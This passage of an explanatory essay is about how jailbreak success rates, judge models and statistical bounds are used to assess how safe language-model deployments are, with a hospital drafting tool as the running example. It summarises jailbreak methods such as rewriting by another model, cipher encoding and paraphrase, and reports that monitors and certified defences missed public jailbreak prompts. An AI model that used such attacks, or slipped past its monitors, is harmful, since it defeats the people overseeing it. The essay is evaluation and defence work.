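A VSM of 0 means all settings work equally well, and a value near 1 means the best one is exceptional. Union Coverage is the share of requests for which the attack succeeds under at least one tested setting.

Researchers tried two attacks on 100 requests. In the first, another model rewrites the request for up to three rounds using one of three templates, which gives nine settings. The second hides the request in a code that the prompt teaches to the target model, and they tested it with 36 settings.

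| Attack and model | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| Rewriting, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Code, Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Code, Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Code, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

The last row matters most to a defender. An attacker who tried all 36 settings would have succeeded on 43% of the requests against Llama 3.1, which looks fairly resistant if judged only by the best single setting's 17%. Repairing the model against only that setting could leave many of these weaknesses in place.

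However, Union Coverage also counts a success if any one of many attempts succeeds, so it rises with the number of settings tested. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal do not report results for repeating the best setting 36 times, so some of the extra coverage may come from the additional attempts and not from the variety of settings. Union Coverage from nine settings also can't be fairly compared with Union Coverage from 36.

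The VSM depends heavily on which settings the researchers include. On Mistral, the six highest success rates for the code attack all came from settings that left every letter unchanged, so the code concealed nothing. If the researchers had tested only those six, the mean success rate would have been 65.7% and the VSM 0.19 instead of 0.80. Adding settings that never work raises the VSM without making the attack less dangerous.

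One could object that only the best rate matters, because an attacker will use whatever works best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal agree that the best rate should be kept, but reply that it cannot show whether other settings break different requests. This reply works for Union Coverage but is weaker for the VSM, because a defender gains little from knowing that an attack has many bad settings unless finding the good ones takes the attacker a lot of time.

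### Whether a better judge would solve the problem

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the confusion to irrelevant text that attacks leave in the answers, such as fictional framing or computer code. Its judge first extracts the parts of an answer that bear on the original question. Two checks then assess whether the extract is relevant and concise, and the program revises it until it stops improving. Finally, the judge decides whether the extract fully answers the question.

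JailMeter agreed with human labels on 97.27% of 330 answers from GPT-4o mini that contained no standard refusal phrase, while eight rival methods scored between 29% and 81%. The human labels seem fairly reliable, since three people who each labelled 100 of the answers largely agreed (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). But only 73 of the 330 answers were successful jailbreaks, so one rival scored 77.9% by labelling every answer a failure. JailMeter's errors show its advantage more clearly, since it missed only four of the 73 successes and raised only five false alarms.

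JailMeter achieved that result with GPT-4o mini as its underlying model. With three other models, its accuracy fell to between 79% and 92%, and with the least accurate of them it found only five of the 73 successes. GPT-4o also did worse than GPT-4o mini, although it is the more capable model. A judge therefore consists of a procedure and a particular model, and a good result for one combination does not establish that another will do as well.

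An independent comparison did not confirm JailMeter's lead. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers, using the same underlying model wherever a judge needed one. On JailMeter's own 330 answers, JADES, a judge that breaks each request into smaller questions, came first with 95.2%. StrongREJECT came second with 93.0%, compared with 80.9% in the JailMeter paper, which used a different model for it. Mu notes that the study compares methods and does not reproduce every judge in its original configuration, so the result does not prove that JADES is the better system. StrongREJECT's two scores suggest that the choice of underlying model can greatly affect a judge's score.

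*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,442 human-verified samples, found that judges did only slightly better than chance on average when the attacks, tested models and subject matter varied as they do in practice. This need not contradict the high scores elsewhere, because a judge that does well on one model's answers may do badly on another's.

Even JailMeter's low error rate would make results unreliable in a test with many attempts. It wrongly marked 5 of 257 unsuccessful answers as successes, or 1.9%. If an attack produced 50 such answers to a request and the errors were independent, the judge would wrongly report at least one success about 63% of the time. Plain refusals are easier to judge, so the real figure would usually be lower. An attacker, or a developer who wants a good score, could also write text to mislead the judge, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

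Better judges can therefore improve measurement validity but not conceptual coherence. With a perfect judge, the attack success rate would still be 1% for one attempt and 60% for 90 attempts.

### Whether to repair the rate or replace it

Chouldechova and colleagues would keep using attack success rates but measure them more strictly. They want researchers to state the threat model and the probability they are estimating, check that complying with each request would be a violation, and report the judge's errors separately for each model and attack. Where the errors differ, statistical methods can partly correct for them. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt work that only looks for examples of failure. A jailbreak that an expert finds and others can reproduce proves a weakness whatever its success rate.

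Nguyen and colleagues ask for similar disclosure but are more sceptical of any single figure. They would report separately how far the model complied, how much harm the answer could do, what resources the attack required, and how much the result depends on the settings. They argue that a combined score would hide what each of these contributes. They would also plot the share of requests on which the attack succeeded against the number of attempts.

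The main argument for a single number is that a hospital has to choose one model and a regulator needs a limit that a company either meets or doesn't. If researchers refuse to combine their measures, buyers will do it themselves, probably with less care. But models A and B in the earlier example have no fixed order, because the safer choice depends on how often an attacker can try. A success rate of 5% also wouldn't distinguish a model that produces mild insults from one that reveals lethal doses.

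Much of this dispute depends on who will use the figure. An outsider who tampers with referral letters may get only a few attempts before hospital staff notice, while a stranger using the hospital's public chatbot may get thousands. Once the hospital has decided which attacker it is worried about, it can read the success rate for that attacker's number of attempts off the curve. A benchmark publisher doesn't know which attacker each buyer is worried about, so it should publish the whole curve. A developer comparing two versions of its own model can use a simple rate, provided it keeps the requests, attempts and settings the same and checks that the judge is equally accurate on both versions.

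Stricter reporting would do little for success rates that have already been published. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define these rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. Correcting such a rate afterwards usually requires a detailed record of every attempt. When they tried to reanalyse existing records for their own study, the records were not detailed enough, so they had to rerun the experiments.

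## Whether a finite test can show that failures are rare enough

Suppose a hospital runs 10,000 letters through its drafting tool and finds no dangerous dose in any draft. The true failure rate may still be above zero, but the hospital can work out how high it could be and decide whether that is low enough.

### The bound from a clean test

Call the true failure rate p. If the trials are independent and resemble the cases the tool will meet in use, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only one time in twenty:

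(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is roughly

p ≈ 3/n

A test of 10,000 trials with no failures cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.03%. In a public service that receives a million similar queries a day, that rate would mean 300 failures a day, though the actual number could be lower or even zero.

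The general method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, also covers tests with failures. One failure in 10,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.047%. A tester who repairs the fault cannot then count the other 9,999 trials as a failure-free test of the repaired tool, because they were run before the repair.

Small samples give very weak bounds. In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues limited themselves to 1,000 tokens, enough to sample about 12 answers to one request. None was harmful, so the Clopper-Pearson method gave an upper bound of 26.4% on the probability of a harmful answer. Their tree search gave a lower bound of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

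The formula also assumes that the judge makes no errors. If a judge misses 16.4% of failures, as the MLCommons judge did, the bound for 10,000 trials rises from 0.03% to about 0.036%. This is a small change, but a judge may miss a larger share of rare and unusual failures. False alarms cause more trouble. A judge that wrongly flags 1.9% of good answers would flag about 190 of the 10,000, and someone would have to read them all before concluding that the test found no failures.

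Testers most easily break the assumption that trials are independent. Suppose the tool always fails on 1% of letters. A tester who tries 10,000 different letters is almost certain to find a failure. A tester who tries 100 different letters 100 times each also runs 10,000 trials, but has a 37% chance of finding no failures.

Published zeros often come from tests of the second kind. An audit in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes an OpenAI result based on repeated runs of a single task, and a Google report on Gemini tests that allowed between 5 and 30 attempts per challenge. These counts can't go directly into the formula. If a developer reports 0% without giving the number of attempts, the figure might be a small number rounded down. The audit deliberately targeted zeros and near-zeros, so it doesn't show how common the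 problem is.

### The targets of safety engineering

Engineers in other fields start from the failure rate they can accept. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic and programmable systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safety function that acts rarely, such as an emergency shutdown, each level limits the chance of failure when the function is needed. For one that acts often or continuously, the level limits dangerous failures per hour. The table adds the amount of failure-free testing needed to support each limit with 95% confidence, calculated with the 3/n rule.

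| Level | Failures per demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below 10⁻¹ | 30 | below 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | below 10⁻² | 300 | below 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | below 10⁻³ | 3,000 | below 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | below 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | below 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) |

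The dose program in the earlier hospital example missed 10 dangerous drafts a year, or about one every 900 hours. That rate is more than 100 times the hourly limit for SIL 1, although a doctor and a pharmacist also checked the drafts.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites even stricter limits of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil aircraft and 10⁻¹² failures per hour for a processor in urban trains. Even the aircraft limit leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

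### Why testing alone cannot reach the strictest targets

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a computer with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

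Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways to shorten the testing. One is to repair each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line to predict later rates. In one test program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would bring the rate down to the mission target, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

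The other is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two or more would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than they would have if the versions had failed independently. To show that joint failures are rare enough, testers would have to run the combined system for as long as any other system.

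Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with a different argument. On their assumptions, someone who has no prior opinion of a program and sees it run for t hours without a failure should give it a 50% chance of running for another t hours without one. To give it the same chance of running for a billion hours, the observer must either have seen it run for a billion hours without a failure or have other very strong reasons for confidence.

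A developer's good record provides little of that confidence. If a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed the next time. After four safe models, that probability would be 5/6, or about 83%.

Testers can run trials faster on language models than on flight computers because they can run many copies at once and each trial takes seconds. At ten seconds per trial, 100 copies would complete the 3 million trials needed for a one-in-a-million bound in about three and a half days. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can establish very low failure rates for a slow system that testers can run much faster than real time. They calculate that testing a system that receives one input a month would take 16 days. But they add that somebody must decide whether each output is right. For language models,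 judging the outputs probably limits testing more than running the trials does.

Some failure rates will still be too low to measure with the number of prompts a tester can run. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) offers a proof that, at such rates, finding no failures is uninformative however varied the prompts are. A stricter judge that flags borderline answers as well as fully harmful ones can help, because borderline answers are more common and so easier to count. An upper bound on the rate of flagged answers is then also an upper bound on the rate of harmful ones.

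### What engineers do instead

The most useful alternative is to design systems that do not need extremely reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines did not let designers assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. If a plant needed a lower probability, its designers had to add a separate safety mechanism. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, similarly want systems whose reliability does not depend on quantities that nobody can measure.

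Regulators took a different approach to airliner software. The industry's guidance, as Littlewood and Strigini quote it, set no numerical limit on software errors because available methods "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". It prescribed good practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini think this falls far short of the assurance needed.

Engineers also keep critical parts simple, change well-tested designs in small steps, and prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. These methods suit a dose-checking program much better than a language model. Nobody can write a complete specification of a good discharge summary, and a newly trained model is not a small step from the old one.

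Adding a separate check still requires evidence, because both checks may fail together. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a result from 2020 that bounds the chance of this without assuming independence. Suppose a dangerous order reaches a patient only if both the dose program and the doctor miss it. The hospital tests each separately on 1,000 dangerous drafts, and neither misses any. If they both missed a share q of such drafts, each alone would miss at least q, so the chance of 2,000 clean trials would be at most (1 − q)²⁰⁰⁰. The bound on q is therefore 3/2,000, or 0.15%. Multiplying the two separate bounds would give 0.0009%, but that assumes the program and the doctor fail independently.

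The reliability target may also be lower in medicine than in aviation. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately reliable robot would reduce the risk. The earlier hospital calculation assumed that one draft in 1,000 contains a dangerous dose. About 3,000 trials with representative letters, none producing a dangerous dose, would support that figure, and most hospitals could run that many.

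### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in the test

The 3/n rule uses only whether each trial failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to learn more from each query by measuring its probability of producing a harmful answer. Among queries that have produced only refusals, that probability may be one in a million for one and one in a thousand for another. Their method measures these probabilities for a small set of queries and uses them to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

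The prediction relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics first used for things like floods. It shows that the highest values in a large sample tend to follow one of three patterns, under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called Gumbel and proceed as follows:

1. Draw m queries from the same source as the later ones, and estimate each query's probability p of producing the harmful behaviour.
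2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. This gives the score expected of the worst query among n, Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.
5. Convert that score back into a probability, exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. The forecast for the worst query in 10,000 is therefore 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2%, and for the worst in 100,000 it is about 1.7%. So even a tester who has seen no harmful answers should expect that, over 100,000 queries,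 the service will receive one that produces a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across as many as 500,000 queries.

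The forecasts were useful but rough. Forecasts of the worst query's probability were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler statistical model. They came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler model. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer, made from 1,000 queries, were off by a factor of about 20.

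Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence as a shortcut, because sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of compute. In a smaller experiment that did sample answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would fail in more than half of its answers.

They also forecast how system prompts would affect a model's answers to multiple-choice questions on topics such as seeking power. The predicted probability of the worst answer was off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 when no tested prompt had yet made the bad answer more likely than the good one. A supplier with thousands of customers could use a similar method to estimate whether any customer's prompt is likely to cause trouble.

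The forecast applies only if later queries come from the same source as the tested ones and attackers do not adapt. It is based on only ten data points and reported without a margin of error. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they tested it over at most three orders of magnitude. Butler and Finelli's warning about extending a line beyond the tested range applies here too.

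### Estimating rare probabilities with an unsafe copy

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, replace the specific sentence with an estimate of how often a model gives any harmful answer to a query. They alter the model's internal activity to create a less safe copy, sample answers from the copy, and correct for the alteration:

estimate = (1/k) × Σ J(r) × P_original(r) / P_unsafe(r), over the k sampled answers r

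Here J(r) is 1 if the judge counts the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. Five such answers in 500 samples would give an estimated failure rate of 10⁻⁵.

Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ with 500 samples, whereas finding no failures in 500 ordinary answers would only put the failure rate below 0.6%. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

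Unlike the 3/n rule, the method gives an estimate rather than a bound. If the original model gives some kind of harmful answer that the unsafe copy rarely gives, the estimate will probably be too low. The researchers checked their results against 10,000 ordinary samples per query, so they could not confirm estimates far below 10⁻⁴. The method also needs access to the model's parameters.

Their most worrying result for testers came from having another model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst paraphrase. Finding no failures with one wording is therefore little evidence that a model will handle another wording safely.

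Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the paraphrases to forecast the worst results in the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But the split was random, so paraphrases of the same request probably appeared in both parts. Forecasting results for new requests would be harder.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make the models themselves more predictable by training agents so that a forecast from a small sample of tasks holds for a larger set.

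### Statistical certificates and their conditions

Other researchers offer certificates, which are bounds that hold with a stated confidence. *Lumos* (2025) explains the usual procedure. The tester specifies a distribution of prompts, draws independent prompts from it, counts how often the system behaves well, and uses the Clopper-Pearson method to bound the true rate. The tester might conclude with 95% confidence that the system answers safely at least 99% of the time. This bound holds only for that distribution, that version of the system, and the judge used to score the answers.

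A certificate can also show that a system is unsafe. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 300 prompts for each task and certified that at least 42% of the prompts in their privacy test were risky for each of five models. It takes far fewer trials to show that a failure rate is large than to show that it is tiny.

Choosing the best of several candidates makes the bound weaker, because one of them may pass every test by luck. To account for this, *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all the prompts being compared. For 100 candidates, the bound after a clean test rises from about 3/n to 7.6/n. A hospital that tried 100 system prompts and kept the one with no failures would need to make the same correction. The guarantee also depends on future attacks resembling the malicious examples in the test.

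In *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026), a compressed model decides the clinical cases in which it is confident enough, and a certificate bounds how often those decisions differ from a reference. The guarantee assumes that the tested patients are an independent sample from the population the model will serve, so a hospital whose patients are older or sicker than those tested could not rely on it. Agreement with the reference also does not prove that a decision is right.

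Changing the population can have a large effect. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), researchers chose confidence thresholds meant to keep the error rate below 20% on one set of questions. On another set, the same thresholds led to error rates of up to 50.6%. No combination of model and question set qualified for a certified error limit of 10%.

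Limits of 10% or 20% are also far above the 10⁻⁴ limit for SIL 4. The same statistical methods could establish a limit of 10⁻⁴, but only with tens of thousands of trials and a system that almost never fails them.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

All these bounds apply to the average failure rate over some source of inputs. Suppose the drafting tool always fails on one wording in a million and never fails on any other wording, so its average failure rate is 10⁻⁶. A test of 10,000 randomly chosen wordings would almost certainly find no failures. The resulting bound of 0.03% would be correct, but an attacker who found the bad wording could still make the tool fail every time.

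Attempts are also not independent when an attacker learns from refusals, and a wording that works can spread. If a thousand people used it in one day, the service would have a thousand failures, regardless of the bound.

More trials from the same source tighten the bound on the average failure rate, but they may never include the wording an attacker will use. Expert attackers search for that wording directly, but a failed search does not produce a bound.

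### Whether a bound over a stated class is still useful

Defenders of certification can reply that every engineering guarantee has conditions, and that a bound over a stated class of attacks is better than none. This reply is strongest when the guarantee covers every attack in the class rather than an average over them. One defence, Erase-and-Check, comes close to this for attacks that add a string of text to the end of a harmful request. It deletes more and more of the ending, up to a set limit, and passes each shortened version to a filter. If the added string is no longer than the limit, one version will be the original request. The defence therefore detects such attacks at least as often, on average, as the filter detects the original requests, however the attacker chose the string.

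Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested attacks outside that class. They ran six defences on six open-weight models with 100 publicly circulating jailbreak prompts written in fluent language. The harmful intent in these prompts lies in the meaning of the whole text, so there is no separate ending to delete. Varying how much text Erase-and-Check deleted did not change the attack success rate. A filter for improbable text detected none of the attacks in 3,000 records, and a conversation monitor missed 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks.

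This does not contradict the proofs, because the attacks did not meet the proofs' conditions. But the attackers could get around the defences without studying them, using prompts that anyone could find online.

A bound over a class is therefore most useful when the attacker cannot go outside that class. A public chatbot accepts any text, so an attacker can always try something the bound doesn't cover. A hospital has more control over the input. If the drafting tool received only two fields from each letter, a drug name from a fixed list and a number, an attacker could alter those fields but couldn't add hidden instructions. The hospital could then test every drug with every plausible dose and would have little need for statistical estimates.

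The bound is also useful for ordinary errors. Patients and doctors don't search for wording that breaks the tool, so a representative sample of past letters is a reasonable guide to future letters. A hospital could use a test with no failures to support a claim about accidents, and rely on restricted permissions and later checks to guard against attacks. It should not combine the two into one failure rate.

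### Testing again after a change

A new model or system prompt invalidates the earlier trials, because they measured a different system. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that a repair to ordinary software may introduce a new fault of unknown size, and the only way they see to gain confidence in the repaired software is to run it for a long time again. Park and colleagues found that even rewording the system prompt can matter for language models.

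The cost of retesting depends mostly on the target. The estimates below assume 2 cents per trial for the model and an automatic judge, a false alarm rate of 1.9%, and two minutes for a person to read each flagged answer. These figures are illustrative, and real prices vary widely.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials | Computing | Flagged answers | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $60 | 57 | 2 hours |
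| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $600 | 570 | 19 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $60,000 | 57,000 | 1,900 hours |

If the supplier updated the model four times a year and the hospital reworded its prompt every month, there would be 16 tests a year. Showing that failures are rarer than one in 10,000 would cost about $9,600 a year and take about 300 hours of reading. Showing that they are rarer than one in a million would cost almost $1 million a year and require about 17 full-time readers.

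The table does not include the cost of collecting the letters. The hospital can reuse them as long as nobody has adjusted the tool to do well on them. Once staff have used a letter the tool failed on to improve the prompt, they need new letters for the next test, or the result will look better than it should.

A hospital can reduce the amount of testing it needs by making fewer changes. It can ask its supplier to keep a fixed version of the model available, and group its own prompt changes into two or three releases a year. Between releases, a run of a few hundred letters would catch a serious deterioration, though 300 trials without a failure only put the failure rate below 1%. However, a fixed model keeps any weakness that the supplier has since repaired. For an urgent repair, the hospital may have to switch to the new version first and rely on its other checks until the full test is finished.
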